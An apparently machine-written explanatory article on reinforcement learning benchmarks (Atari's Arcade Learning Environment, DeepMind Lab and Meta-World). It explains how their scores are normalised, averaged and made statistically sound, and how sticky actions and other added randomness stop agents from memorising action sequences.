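# Atari, DeepMind Lab and Meta-World as tests of reinforcement learning agents

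## Reinforcement learning and the three suites

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right answers. The program acts, receives a number that scores what happened, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total score. To compare two learning methods, researchers run both on the same collection of simulated tasks, called a benchmark. Three such benchmarks are the Atari 2600 video games of the Arcade Learning Environment (2013), the first-person 3D worlds of DeepMind Lab (2016) and the robot-arm tasks of Meta-World (2019). The same small set of definitions covers all three, although they look very different.

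### The learning loop

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of coloured bricks at the top. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout*, a documentation page from the non-profit that now maintains the Atari software, lists four actions: do nothing, fire, move right and move left. The player has five lives, and the points scored for each brick depend on its colour.

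The learning program is the agent, and the game is its environment. At each step, the agent receives an image of the screen (the observation) and picks one of the four actions. The game then advances slightly and returns a new image and a reward, which is the number of points just scored. The reward is usually zero because most steps don't break a brick. This cycle repeats many thousands of times.

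An untrained agent playing Breakout presses buttons more or less at random. Occasionally the paddle happens to be under the ball, the ball bounces up and breaks a brick, and the agent scores points. The learning method then makes the choices that came before the points a little more likely. It is hard to tell which of those choices earned the points, because the brick breaks well after the paddle hits the ball, and the agent may have moved left and right a dozen times in between. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning deals with this delay between an action and its reward.

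The agent must learn even to start the game. The Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the general manual for the Atari software, lists Breakout among a handful of games that stay frozen until the player presses the fire button. An agent that never fires sees a still picture, earns no reward, and never reaches the end of the game. The agent must also press fire again after each lost life.

The boundary between agent and environment is partly a matter of convention. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, counts anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. By that rule, a robot's motors and joints belong to the environment, even though they are inside the robot. The calculation of the reward does too, because an agent that could change its own reward would have no task left.

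### States, policies and returns

The mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, writes it as five objects:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- a probability distribution over starting states;
- a reward function, which gives the reward for taking each action in each state;
- a transition function, which gives the probability p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s.

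"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. A state must therefore contain everything about the past that affects the future.

A single Breakout image fails this condition. It shows where the ball is but not which way it is travelling, so the right move could be left or right. A partially observed Markov decision process models such cases by adding a set of possible observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation given the true state and the action taken. The agent never receives the state itself and has to infer what it can. With full observation, some optimal policy needs only the current state, but with partial observation, a policy that uses only the current observation is generally not optimal. The agent can instead keep a running estimate of how probable each state is, or base its choice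 on recent history. Castro places the Atari games in this partially observed class, and most Atari agents use a short history, usually the last four images they received.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s or, when the state is hidden, for each observed history. The agent learns by changing its policy based on experience.

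What the policy should achieve is a high return, meaning the total reward from some moment on. Breakout divides naturally into episodes: one episode runs from the reset to the end of the game, and the next begins afresh whatever happened before. Within an episode the simplest return from time t is the plain sum of the rewards still to come:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + Rₜ₊₂ + Rₜ₊₃ + … up to the last step.

Most learning methods work with a discounted return instead, in which later rewards count for less:

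Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a brick will break 40 steps from now. With γ at 0.99, its points count for 0.99³⁹ of their full value, about 68 per cent. With γ at 0.9, they count for less than 2 per cent, and an agent trained that way has almost no reason to set up the shot. With γ at 0, only the next reward matters. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

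Each return contains the next one (Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁), so an agent can learn before an episode ends. Most methods estimate a value for each state, which is the average return from that state under the current policy. By the Bellman equation, a state's value equals the average of the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, taken over the actions the policy might choose and the outcomes that might follow. If the two sides differ after a step of play, the method adjusts its estimate to bring them closer. Over many updates, the reward for breaking a brick raises the estimated values of earlier states, step by step, back to the paddle movement that caused it.

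Castro points out that agents typically train on the discounted return, while published Atari scores are the undiscounted sum of rewards in an episode.

Reinforcement learning rests on an assumption that Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, that a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward over time. They advise that the reward should specify what to achieve, not how to achieve it. For example, a chess program should be rewarded for winning. If it is also rewarded for capturing pieces, it may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

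### The Arcade Learning Environment

In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2013) introduced software for testing agents on Atari 2600 games. They built it on Stella, an open-source program that imitates the console on a modern computer. The Atari 2600 went on sale in 1977, and over 500 original games came out for it, including shooters, sports games, puzzles and adventures.

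The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, and a cartridge typically holds 2 to 4 kilobytes of game code. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with up to 128 colours. The joystick has nine positions, including the centre, and the player can press the button or not in each, giving 18 actions. In many games some of these actions have no effect, and the software drops them by default, leaving four in Breakout, for example. An agent normally receives the screen image, but it can instead receive a greyscale version or the contents of the 128 bytes of memory.

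The reward is normally the change in the game's score from one frame (one screen image) to the next. An episode starts after a reset and ends when the game is over or, if the researcher sets a limit, after a fixed number of frames. A few games need that limit. In Tennis, for example, a player can keep the match going for ever by refusing to serve. Speed was a large part of the emulator's appeal, since it could produce up to 6,000 frames a second, compared with the console's 60. Researchers can also save the exact state of a game and return to it later, so a planning program can try several continuations before choosing a move.

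Bellemare and colleagues offered the Arcade Learning Environment as a platform for "general, domain-independent AI technology". Their long-term goal was an algorithm competent in many tasks without being tailored to any of them. To test for it, they wanted tasks varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble problems that come up in practice, and made by somebody else. The last condition guards against experimenters designing problems, knowingly or not, to suit their own methods. Commercial games for human players met it well.

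"The Arcade Learning Environment" also follows the machine learning rule of not testing on data used for development. The researchers adjusted their methods on five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders). For the test, they started with the 381 games then listed on Wikipedia and kept the 123 that had their own article, a single-player mode and suitable content and that ran in the emulator. They then drew 50 of those at random. Ideally, they wrote, a method would be run on the test games only once, with no chance to modify it afterwards.

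The "unseen" games tested whether an algorithm, with its settings and its way of encoding the screen, would carry over from one game to another. Each method started learning from scratch on every test game, so an agent trained on Seaquest was not expected to play Boxing. The method learned for 5,000 episodes, then played 500 more with learning switched off. The reported score was the average over those 500 episodes and over 30 such trials. In the 2013 sense, a general method was one that could learn many games separately, which is different from and easier than producing a single trained agent that plays them all.

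"The Arcade Learning Environment: An Evaluation Platform for General Agents" describes Atari as a stepping stone, attainable fairly soon but hard enough to need new ideas. It suggests that once agents had mastered Atari, the field could move on to the Commodore 64, then to Nintendo's machines, and so on up to the consoles of the time.

### DeepMind Lab

*DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) describes the next suite, a 3D platform that DeepMind had been using internally and was now releasing to everyone. DeepMind, Google's AI research company in London, had already used Atari extensively. The new platform runs on the engine of Quake III Arena, a 1999 shooting game by id Software, with new science-fiction scenery.

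Beattie and colleagues had a partly philosophical reason for making DeepMind Lab three-dimensional. The only known general intelligence arose in animals, through evolution, development and learning in a physically rich world, and they thought that much of it might depend on that richness. Real robots would also provide that richness, but they are expensive and cannot run faster than real time. In the launch announcement, *Open-sourcing DeepMind Lab* (2016), Beattie, Leibo and colleagues wrote that a person who had grown up in a world that looked like Space Invaders or Pac-Man would probably not have achieved much general intelligence.

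In DeepMind Lab, the agent's body is a floating orb with a swivelling camera. The agent observes the colour image from that camera, at a resolution the researcher chooses. Researchers can add the distance to whatever each pixel shows and the orb's velocity, though in the designers' experience the image and the reward are enough for training. The camera shows only what is in front of it and not hidden by walls, so most of the level is out of view. The agent can move forwards or backwards, sidestep, jump, crouch, turn its view horizontally or vertically and, in some levels, fire a harmless laser to tag an opponent. It can do several of these at once. The game advances only after the agent chooses an action, so a slow agent is not at a disadvantage.

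Each DeepMind Lab level has its own scoring. In the fruit-gathering levels, apples give a small reward, melons a large one and lemons a small penalty. In laser tag, the agent gets 1 point for each opponent it tags. Other levels are mazes, some fixed and some newly generated for each episode. Episodes have a time limit, 90 seconds by default according to DeepMind's level documentation, which also describes a switch for levels that researchers hold back for testing. Anyone can write new levels in Lua, a simple scripting language.

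For its first year or so, DeepMind Lab had example levels but no agreed set for comparing agents. Soyer, Purves and Espeholt (2018) announced DMLab-30, a set of 30 levels, in *Scalable agent architecture for distributed training*. Its tasks include foraging for mushrooms, following text commands phrased like speech, and using keys to open doors. All 30 levels share one format for observations and actions so that a single agent can train on the whole set, which was not an aim of the original Atari protocol.

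### Meta-World

Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) built the third suite, *Meta-World*, to test two kinds of learning across tasks. Multi-task reinforcement learning trains one agent on several tasks and tests it on those same tasks. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it can learn a new one with little practice. The team found existing tests unsuitable for either purpose. Atari games differ so much in appearance, controls and objectives that an agent can reuse little of what it learns from one game to another. The tasks in the usual meta-learning tests were too similar, such as having a simulated robot run in a new direction or at a new speed after it had learned to run in others.

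Meta-World aims for a middle ground, with tasks that differ in kind but each draw on some mix of reaching, pushing and grasping, so skill at one could plausibly help with another. All 50 tasks use a simulated version of the Sawyer, a real industrial robot arm, at a table with everyday objects. They include opening a drawer, closing a door, pressing a button and putting a peg in a hole. MuJoCo, a physics simulator that handles contact between objects quickly, computes what happens when the gripper touches something. The positions of the object and the goal vary within every task. Otherwise, as Yu and colleagues observed, an agent could tell a door from a drawer by memorising where each one stands.

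In the standard version of Meta-World, the agent receives 39 numbers rather than a camera image. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the current release, lists them. Eighteen describe the present moment: three for the position of the robot's hand, one for how far the gripper is open, and seven for each of two objects (three for position, four for orientation). Another eighteen give the same measurements from the previous step, and the last three give the position of the goal. If a task has only one object, zeros fill the unused places. Zeros also replace the goal in the meta-learning tests, where the agent has to work out what to do by trial and error.

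In Meta-World, an action is four numbers between −1 and 1. Three move the hand in space and the fourth works the gripper; the agent does not control individual joints. The designers wrote a reward function for each task that guides the arm at nearly every step. In a pick-and-place task, for example, the agent earns some reward for reaching towards the object, more for grasping it, and the maximum of 10 for bringing it to the goal. This 0-to-10 scale dates from a later revision of the suite. Because the reward does not directly show whether the agent completed the task, each task also has a separate yes-or-no test of success, which typically requires the object to end up within a small distance of its goal, such as 5 centimetres.

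### The suites side by side

In Atari, the rewards come from the score that a game's programmers wrote for human players. In DeepMind Lab, the level's designer chose the rewards, and in Meta-World, researchers designed them to make each task learnable. The usual measures of performance differ as a result. Most papers on Atari and DeepMind Lab use a human-normalised score, which is scaled so that random play is 0 and a reference human is 1. The table also includes an interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of a set of results.

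| | Arcade Learning Environment | DeepMind Lab | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Screen image, 210 × 160 pixels; optionally the 128 bytes of memory | First-person colour image; optionally depth and velocity | 39 numbers for the hand, objects and goal |
| Action | One of up to 18 joystick and button combinations | Several at once: moving, looking, jumping, crouching, tagging | Four numbers: hand movement in three dimensions, and the gripper |
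| Reward | Change in the game's score | Points set by the level's designer | 0 to 10 at each step, for progress on the task |
| Source of variation | Different games; modes and difficulty settings; optional random repetition of actions | Different levels; changing start and goal locations; newly generated mazes | 50 tasks; changing object and goal positions within each |
| Usual metric | Human-normalised score, as a median or interquartile mean over games | On DMLab-30, mean human-normalised score with each level capped at 1 | Mean success rate over the evaluation tasks |

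## Human-normalised scores and how they are averaged

In 2015 DeepMind published Atari results for the deep Q-network, or DQN, an agent that averaged about 401 points a game on Breakout and 42,684 on Video Pinball. The raw scores don't show which performance is better, and an average of the two would hardly depend on Breakout. Summarising a whole suite in one figure requires putting the scores on a common scale and then choosing how to average them, and both the scale and the averaging method can change which agent ranks higher.

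### The formula

DQN is a neural network that estimates, for each possible action, the return that would follow. DeepMind trained a separate copy on each of 49 games, for about 38 days of game time per game, with the same architecture and settings throughout. The team then rescaled each game's score using two reference points, random play and a human player:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

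*From Pixels to Actions*, Google Research's post about the result, gives the same formula multiplied by 100, so the human score is 100 per cent.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which introduced an improved version of DQN, reprints the original scores. On Breakout, random play averaged 1.7 points, the human 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's normalised score is therefore (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 13.27, or 1,327 per cent. On Montezuma's Revenge, random play and DQN both scored 0, while the human scored 4,366.7. DQN's normalised score is therefore 0 per cent, meaning that it did no better than random play after 38 days of practice.

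DQN's developers counted a game as "human-level" if the agent reached 75 per cent of the human score on this scale. It did so on 29 of the 49 games. With a threshold of 100 per cent, the count falls to 23. The six games on which it scored between 75 and 100 per cent are Enduro, Fishing Derby, H.E.R.O., Ice Hockey, Q*bert and Up and Down.

Some of the largest percentages are due more to the human's small lead over random play than to the agent's skill, because the formula divides by that lead. In Boxing, the human averaged 4.3 points and random play 0.1, so each extra point adds 24 percentage points to an agent's score. In Video Pinball, where DQN got its highest normalised score of 2,539 per cent, the human scored 17,298 and random play 16,257, a lead of about 6 per cent.

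*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* also reports a test in which each game starts from a position reached by a human expert. In Video Pinball, the human score on this test (15,641) is lower than the random score (20,452), so the denominator, human minus random, is negative. The paper's Video Pinball percentages for this test can be reproduced only by ignoring the denominator's minus sign.

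### The tester and the record holders

The human was a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each. The average score became the reference. Conditions were fairly close to the agent's, with the same emulator, no sound, and no pausing or saving. "Human-level" in this literature therefore means roughly as good as a skilled player on the first day with a game.

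Later papers often use a different set of human scores, which makes the percentages harder to compare. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) lists a human score of 742 on Assault, down from 1,496 in 2015, and 16,927 on Beam Rider, up from 5,775. With the newer human scores, DQN's 2015 game scores give 604 per cent on Assault instead of 246, and 39 per cent on Beam Rider instead of 120.

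Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, objected to using the tester as the human reference. They argued that claims of superhuman Atari play should meet a standard similar to that for Go and StarCraft, where AI researchers had measured their programs against champions. They replaced the tester's score with the human world record for each game, taken from the website Twin Galaxies, which had records for 58 of their 61 games. On the usual scale, the median record is about 4,400 per cent, which means that the typical record holder's lead over random play is about 44 times the tester's.

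The world records are part of a protocol that Toromanoff and colleagues named SABER, the Standardized Atari Benchmark for Reinforcement learning. It fixes the emulator settings and removes the usual time limit on episodes, since people set many of the records over several hours of play. An episode ends early only if the agent goes five minutes without reward. Researchers report the average over 100 consecutive training episodes at set points, not the score of the best agent found during training. They then sort the agent's result on each game into one of five classes, from "failing" (below 1 per cent of the record) to "superhuman" (above 100 per cent).

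Toromanoff and colleagues applied this to Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN (*Rainbow*, 2017). On the tester's scale, Rainbow had a median of about 200 per cent and appeared well above human level. On the record scale, its median was 2.8 per cent, and it beat the record in 3 of the 58 games. An improved version, Rainbow-IQN, reached 3.1 per cent and beat 4 records. In three of those four games (Asteroids, Atlantis and Defender), the agent was still scoring after 100 hours, so its total had no natural limit. Most of the other games fell into the two lowest classes.

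The table sets DQN's 2015 scores against both references.

| Game | Random | Tester | DQN | DQN on the tester's scale | World record | DQN on the record scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% | 864 | 46% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,708% | 100 | 72% |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% | 89,218,328 | 0.03% |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 121% | 621,535 | 0.3% |
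| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% | 1,219,200 | 0% |

The last column puts DQN at a disadvantage because its test games stopped after five minutes. World records are also a harsh standard, even under SABER, because a record is the best game anyone has reported, while an agent's score is an average over many games. Few human players would get out of the "failing" class on Video Pinball. Still, Toromanoff and colleagues are right about the word "superhuman". Beating someone with two hours of practice doesn't show that an agent is superhuman, and in games like Space Invaders, scores far above the tester's were possible. Researchers kept using the tester's scores, which are convenient for comparing agents and don't have to come from an expert for that purpose.

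### Four ways to average

A mean or median combines the normalised scores into one number. DQN's mean over the 49 games is 241 per cent, while its median, the score of the middle-ranked game (Fishing Derby), is 93.5 per cent. DQN therefore seems more than twice as good as the tester when judged by the mean, but slightly worse when judged by the median. The mean is higher because of a few very large scores. Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout supply 47 per cent of the total, and without them the mean drops to 136 per cent.

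The median avoids that problem but has a different one, which a small invented example makes plain. Suppose that two agents, A and B, play five games and get these normalised scores:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Game 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Game 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Game 4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Game 5 | 0.8 | 12.0 |
| **Mean** | 0.56 | **2.66** |
| **Median** | 0.5 | **0.6** |
| **Interquartile mean** | **0.53** | 0.43 |
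| **Mean, capped at 1** | **0.56** | 0.46 |

B wins on the mean only because of Game 5. It also wins on the median, although it learned nothing in two of the five games. The median depends only on the middle score, so replacing B's two zeros with 0.5 or −3 would not change it.

The interquartile mean (IQM) averages only the middle half of the results. With five results, this amounts to dropping the lowest and the highest and averaging the other three. For B, this removes the 12.0 and one of the zeros, but the other zero remains and lowers the average, so A has the higher IQM.

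Another way to handle the outlier is to cap the scores, as is usual on DMLab-30. Any score above a chosen limit, usually 1, counts as that limit, and the mean is taken over all the games, which gives (0 + 0 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 1) / 5 = 0.46 for B. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) caps scores on the world-record scale. With a cap of 1, the mean reaches 1 only if the agent matches the human on every game. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Agent57 was the first agent to do this on the standard 57 Atari games, in 2020, after 78 billion frames. The drawback is that improvement on a game no longer counts once the agent has passed the human.

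DQN's 49 per-game scores give an IQM of about 102 per cent and a capped mean of about 72 per cent. The same results therefore put DQN at 2.4 times human level, about human level or well below it, depending on the average used.

None of these measures is correct in general. B is better than A in three of the five games, and someone who needed an agent only for Game 5 would choose B. The IQM can also miss complete failures. If an agent scores zero on a few hard games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, in every run, all those zeros can fall into the bottom quarter of scores, which the IQM discards. The capped mean includes those zeros, so it complements the IQM.

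### Few runs and wide intervals

So far each game has had one score per agent, but scores vary between training runs. If researchers train the same agent twice with different seeds (the starting numbers for the random number generator), the two copies begin with different networks, explore differently and may end up with very different scores. Averaging over more runs would reduce this variation, but five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Most papers therefore report between three and ten runs, and often give only the median or mean, with no indication of how far off it might be.

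Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much an agent's median score can vary by luck. They used Atari 100k, a smaller test with 26 games in which an agent gets only two to three hours of play per game. They trained each of five well-known agents 100 times on every game. From those 100 runs they drew small random sets, of the size a normal paper would use, and computed the median score for each set. They repeated the draw many thousands of times to find the range of scores a team could have published for the same agent by luck alone.

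Some published medians were far above the agent's expected median and others far below. An agent called DER may be better than one called OTR, although its published numbers are lower. Agarwal and colleagues found that settling such questions with the median takes closer to 50 to 100 runs, rather than the 20 or 30 that researchers tended to think were enough. They also found that the medians from two separate batches of 100 runs of the same agent could differ by as much as 20 per cent.

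Small samples also bias the median. The median of noisy game averages differs, on average, from the median of the true averages, and the size and direction of the difference depend on the agent. For the agent SPR, the expected median with 5 runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03. By comparison, SPR's average improvement over the agent it was compared with, a version of DrQ, was 0.08.

Some apparent progress came from how agents were scored rather than from luck. Most papers report an agent's score at the end of training, but the paper on CURL, another of the five agents, used a method that picks out maximum scores. The published comparison put CURL ahead of DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, DER came out far ahead.

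Their main remedy is to report a range along with each average. A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the whole experiment. To get one from a handful of runs, they use a stratified bootstrap. Suppose there are 10 runs on each of 26 games:

1. For each game separately, draw 10 scores at random from its 10 runs, putting each score back after drawing it, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
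2. Pool the 260 scores and compute the IQM, which means dropping the lowest 65 and the highest 65 and averaging the remaining 130.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the answers.

In their checks, the intervals were about as reliable as they should be with 10 runs, but too narrow with 3. Intervals for the IQM were much narrower than those for the median, because the IQM uses half of all the scores, while the median depends on only one or two. The main practical argument for the IQM is therefore that it can detect a given improvement with far fewer runs.

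Agarwal and colleagues then re-examined well-known results on the full Atari benchmark. M-IQN had been reported to have a higher median than a version of Rainbow, but the two agents' intervals overlapped heavily. C51 was considered a substantial improvement on DQN, but their intervals also overlapped once DQN used a more modern optimiser. In both cases, nobody could tell from the data which agent was better, though the overlap does not prove that they were equally good. The order of the agents also changed with the choice of average. Newer agents tended to do well on the median and IQM but less well on a measure based on capped scores, so much of the progress had come in games where agents already beat the human, with less progress in the hard games.

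The same caution applies to the SABER results. Toromanoff and colleagues ran most games only once, because the full set takes about a year on one graphics processor. On the 14 games that they ran five times, the median had a standard deviation of around 0.2 percentage points, so Rainbow-IQN's lead of 0.3 points over Rainbow could be due to chance. Both agents fall short of the world records by far more than noise could plausibly explain.

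Other papers have adopted these recommendations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), for example, reports the IQM with 95 per cent bootstrap intervals. It tests agents on modified versions of each game and averages the scores across a game's versions before combining games, so that a game with many versions does not count for more.

### Which games go into the average

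An average score and its interval apply only to the games included. Many papers use a subset of the Atari games to save computing time, and the subsets vary. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on several selections of games, using five seeds per agent and reporting the IQM with bootstrap intervals. The ranking of the two agents could change with the selection. This is surprising because Rainbow is DQN with six improvements added, and most researchers would call it the stronger agent. The intervals do not account for this effect because they measure only the uncertainty from the runs and treat the list of games as fixed.

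The raw scores in *Rainbow* show how the choice of games can change which agent looks better. On Alien, Rainbow scored 9,492 against 4,056 for distributional DQN, which contains just one of Rainbow's six improvements. On Breakout, distributional DQN scored 612.5 and Rainbow only 417.5. A subset with several games like Breakout would make Rainbow look worse than distributional DQN. A researcher could end up with such a subset without being dishonest, by picking games that are popular or quick to learn, or those on which the new method happened to work during development. Bellemare and colleagues guarded against the last of these in 2013 by tuning on five games and testing on others, but Castro notes that this practice has become less common.

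To create Atari-5, published in 2023, Matthew Aitchison, Penny Sweetser and Marcus Hutter gathered the published scores of many algorithms and looked for the five games that best predict an algorithm's median score over all 57. They used linear regression, which predicts the median from a weighted sum of the five scores on a logarithmic scale. They judged games by how well they predict the median in combination, so two games that favour the same agents are unlikely to both be included. The estimates fall within about 10 per cent of the true 57-game median. Five games can predict the median this closely because scores on many Atari games rise and fall together across algorithms.

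An error of 10 per cent is small enough to separate DQN from Double DQN, whose medians on the original 49 games were 93.5 and 114.7 per cent, but too large for the narrow margins that many papers report. The weights also come from the results of past algorithms. If a new method were unusually good at, say, games that need long exploration, the old correlations might not hold for it, and the five games could miss the improvement. If researchers begin to tune their agents on those five games, scores on them will gradually stop predicting scores on the other 52. Atari-5 seems much better than a subset chosen by habit as a quick first check, but a claim about the full suite still requires results from all 57 games.

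Castro draws a more radical conclusion and advises researchers to pay less attention to aggregate scores and analyse results game by game. An average over 57 games can't show which games a new method helped in, whether those games have something in common, or whether earlier work found the same pattern. Someone would need to know these things to judge whether the method will work on a new problem. Castro also co-wrote the 2021 statistics paper, so this advice doesn't come from a general dislike of averages.

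Results for single games are the noisiest. With five runs, the confidence interval for one game is wide and the bootstrap becomes unreliable, which is why Agarwal and colleagues pooled the runs from all games. Among 57 separate comparisons, a few will show a large gain by chance, and a researcher looking for a pattern will probably find one. Game-by-game analysis therefore works best when it tests a prediction made in advance, for instance that a new exploration method will help in Montezuma's Revenge and make no difference in Pong. A summary score is still better evidence of whether a method helps overall.

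Agarwal and colleagues also suggest a graph called a performance profile, which keeps more detail than any average. For every possible score, it shows the fraction of all runs that scored higher. In their profiles for the full Atari benchmark, an agent named IQN seems better than Rainbow at scores of 2 and above, and worse below that. This means that IQN has more runs at twice the tester's level or higher, while Rainbow has fewer very poor runs. A single average would rank one agent above the other without showing this difference.

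## Emulator settings, randomness and training budgets in Atari

Besides the learning method, an Atari score depends on the emulator settings and how long the agent trains. Papers have differed in both, so two scores on the same game can come from tests of quite different difficulty. The oldest concern is that the original software had no randomness.

### Memorised action sequences

The Atari 2600 has no built-in source of random numbers. In the first versions of the Arcade Learning Environment, every episode began in exactly the same state, and the same joystick moves always produced the same result. An agent could therefore find one sequence of moves that scored well and repeat it, ignoring the screen.

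This kind of policy is called open-loop. A closed-loop policy chooses each action based on what the agent observes, so it can still work if the ball arrives a moment late. In a deterministic game, the score alone doesn't show which kind of policy an agent has learned.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, used a deliberately simple agent called the Brute to find out how far memorisation could get. The Brute stores its experience as a tree. Each point in the tree stands for a complete history, meaning every action and every image since the start of the episode. The method has four steps:

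1. The Brute follows the best sequence of actions it has found so far. Now and then it takes a random action instead, which may start a new branch. It does this less often at points it has visited many times, so it experiments less in the early part of the game.
2. When the episode ends, the Brute adds the new branch and its rewards to the tree.
3. It then works backwards from the last step. The value of an action is the reward that followed it plus the value of the best known action at the next point. Untried actions get a value of minus infinity, so the Brute never relies on them.
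4. In the next episode, it follows whichever sequence now has the highest value.

In a deterministic game, one try is enough to learn where an action leads. The value at the root of the tree is a score that the Brute can get again by repeating the same moves. However, the Brute can't apply what it learns in one situation to another. Two histories that differ in a single early move are separate points in the tree, even if the screens look identical from then on.

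The Brute is crude, but according to Machado and colleagues, it outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games in a 2015 comparison.

### Sticky actions and no-op starts

Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called sticky actions. At every frame, the emulator repeats the action it carried out in the previous frame with probability ς, usually 0.25, and otherwise carries out the agent's new action. If the agent chooses one action for every four frames, the new action starts in the first frame three times out of four, and the chance that it misses all four frames is 0.25⁴, or 1 in 256. These delays are short, but they make a long memorised sequence unlikely to run exactly as planned. For a sequence that changes action 20 times, the chance is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent.

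Machado and colleagues tested the Brute with and without sticky actions on the five games that Bellemare and colleagues had used for development in 2013. They compared it with DQN and with Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST, a simpler learner that uses hand-designed image features instead of a neural network. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes of training, which lasted 50 million frames.

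| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ) | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute had the best score on two of the five games without sticky actions, but came last on all five with them. Its Space Invaders score fell to 148, the same as the score for random play in DeepMind's 2015 results. DQN's scores barely changed. Machado and colleagues fairly concluded that only the Brute's scores fell substantially, although Sarsa(λ) also lost nearly a fifth of its score on Asterix and Space Invaders.

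The Brute is an extreme case, but Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone saw a similar pattern in 2015 with an agent that evolves its neural networks. The version that memorised did better in the deterministic games but much worse with mild randomness added. A version trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but coped better with randomness.

DeepMind had tried a different remedy for DQN. At the start of each test episode, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps, usually up to 30. These "no-op starts" slightly vary the game's starting state without interfering with the agent's later actions. They stop an agent from succeeding with a single fixed sequence of actions. But the game is still deterministic after the start, and a maximum of 30 steps gives at most 31 different starts, so an agent could memorise a sequence for each. Machado and colleagues noted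 that methods like the Brute still do well under no-op starts, and that the waiting has no effect in Freeway.

They also considered other remedies. Episodes can start from positions that a human player reached, but the scores are hard to compare because an agent that takes over a game of Pong halfway through can no longer score the full 21 points. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones can be too harsh. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one wrong hop can be fatal. With sticky actions, the agent can release the joystick before it lands near the edge, and the previous action will probably have stopped repeating by the time it lands.

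The way randomness is added can decide whether a comparison is fair. Go-Explore, a 2018 exploration method, achieved its first published scores by resetting the emulator or replaying memorised actions to return to earlier positions. Irpan (2018), in *go explore*, pointed out that these scores were obtained with only random starts, while the earlier results they appeared to beat came from agents that also had to handle sticky actions.

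### Randomness that sticky actions leave out

Sticky actions affect only the timing of the agent's own moves. In Breakout, the ball still bounces exactly as the game's rules dictate, and a brick always breaks when the ball hits it. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, modified four Atari games to separate several kinds of uncertainty:

- **Unreliable actions.** The game sometimes carries out a different action from the one the agent chose. Sticky actions belong here.
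- **Random events.** Something happens by chance whatever the agent does, such as a brick surviving a hit.
- **Drift.** The rules change partway through, so the transition function p(s′ | s, a) also depends on the time.
- **Incomplete observation.** Either the agent has to work out the state from the image, as in the ordinary games, or the image lacks something important, such as the ball.

Barsainyan and colleagues tested DreamerV3 and STORM, two agents that learn a model of the game and practise inside it. They trained both from scratch on each version for 100,000 agent steps, with three seeds. The experiment therefore measures how well the agents learn under uncertainty, and a trained agent never has to face a change it hasn't seen. These are the average scores on Breakout:

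| Version of Breakout | DreamerV3 | STORM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 60.7 | 24.2 |
| A random action replaces the agent's choice 30% of the time | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| A hit brick survives, with no points, 25% of the time | 13.8 | 16.4 |
| Ball hidden for much of its path | 10.7 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary game for 300 steps, then ball hidden as above | 14.9 | 20.5 |

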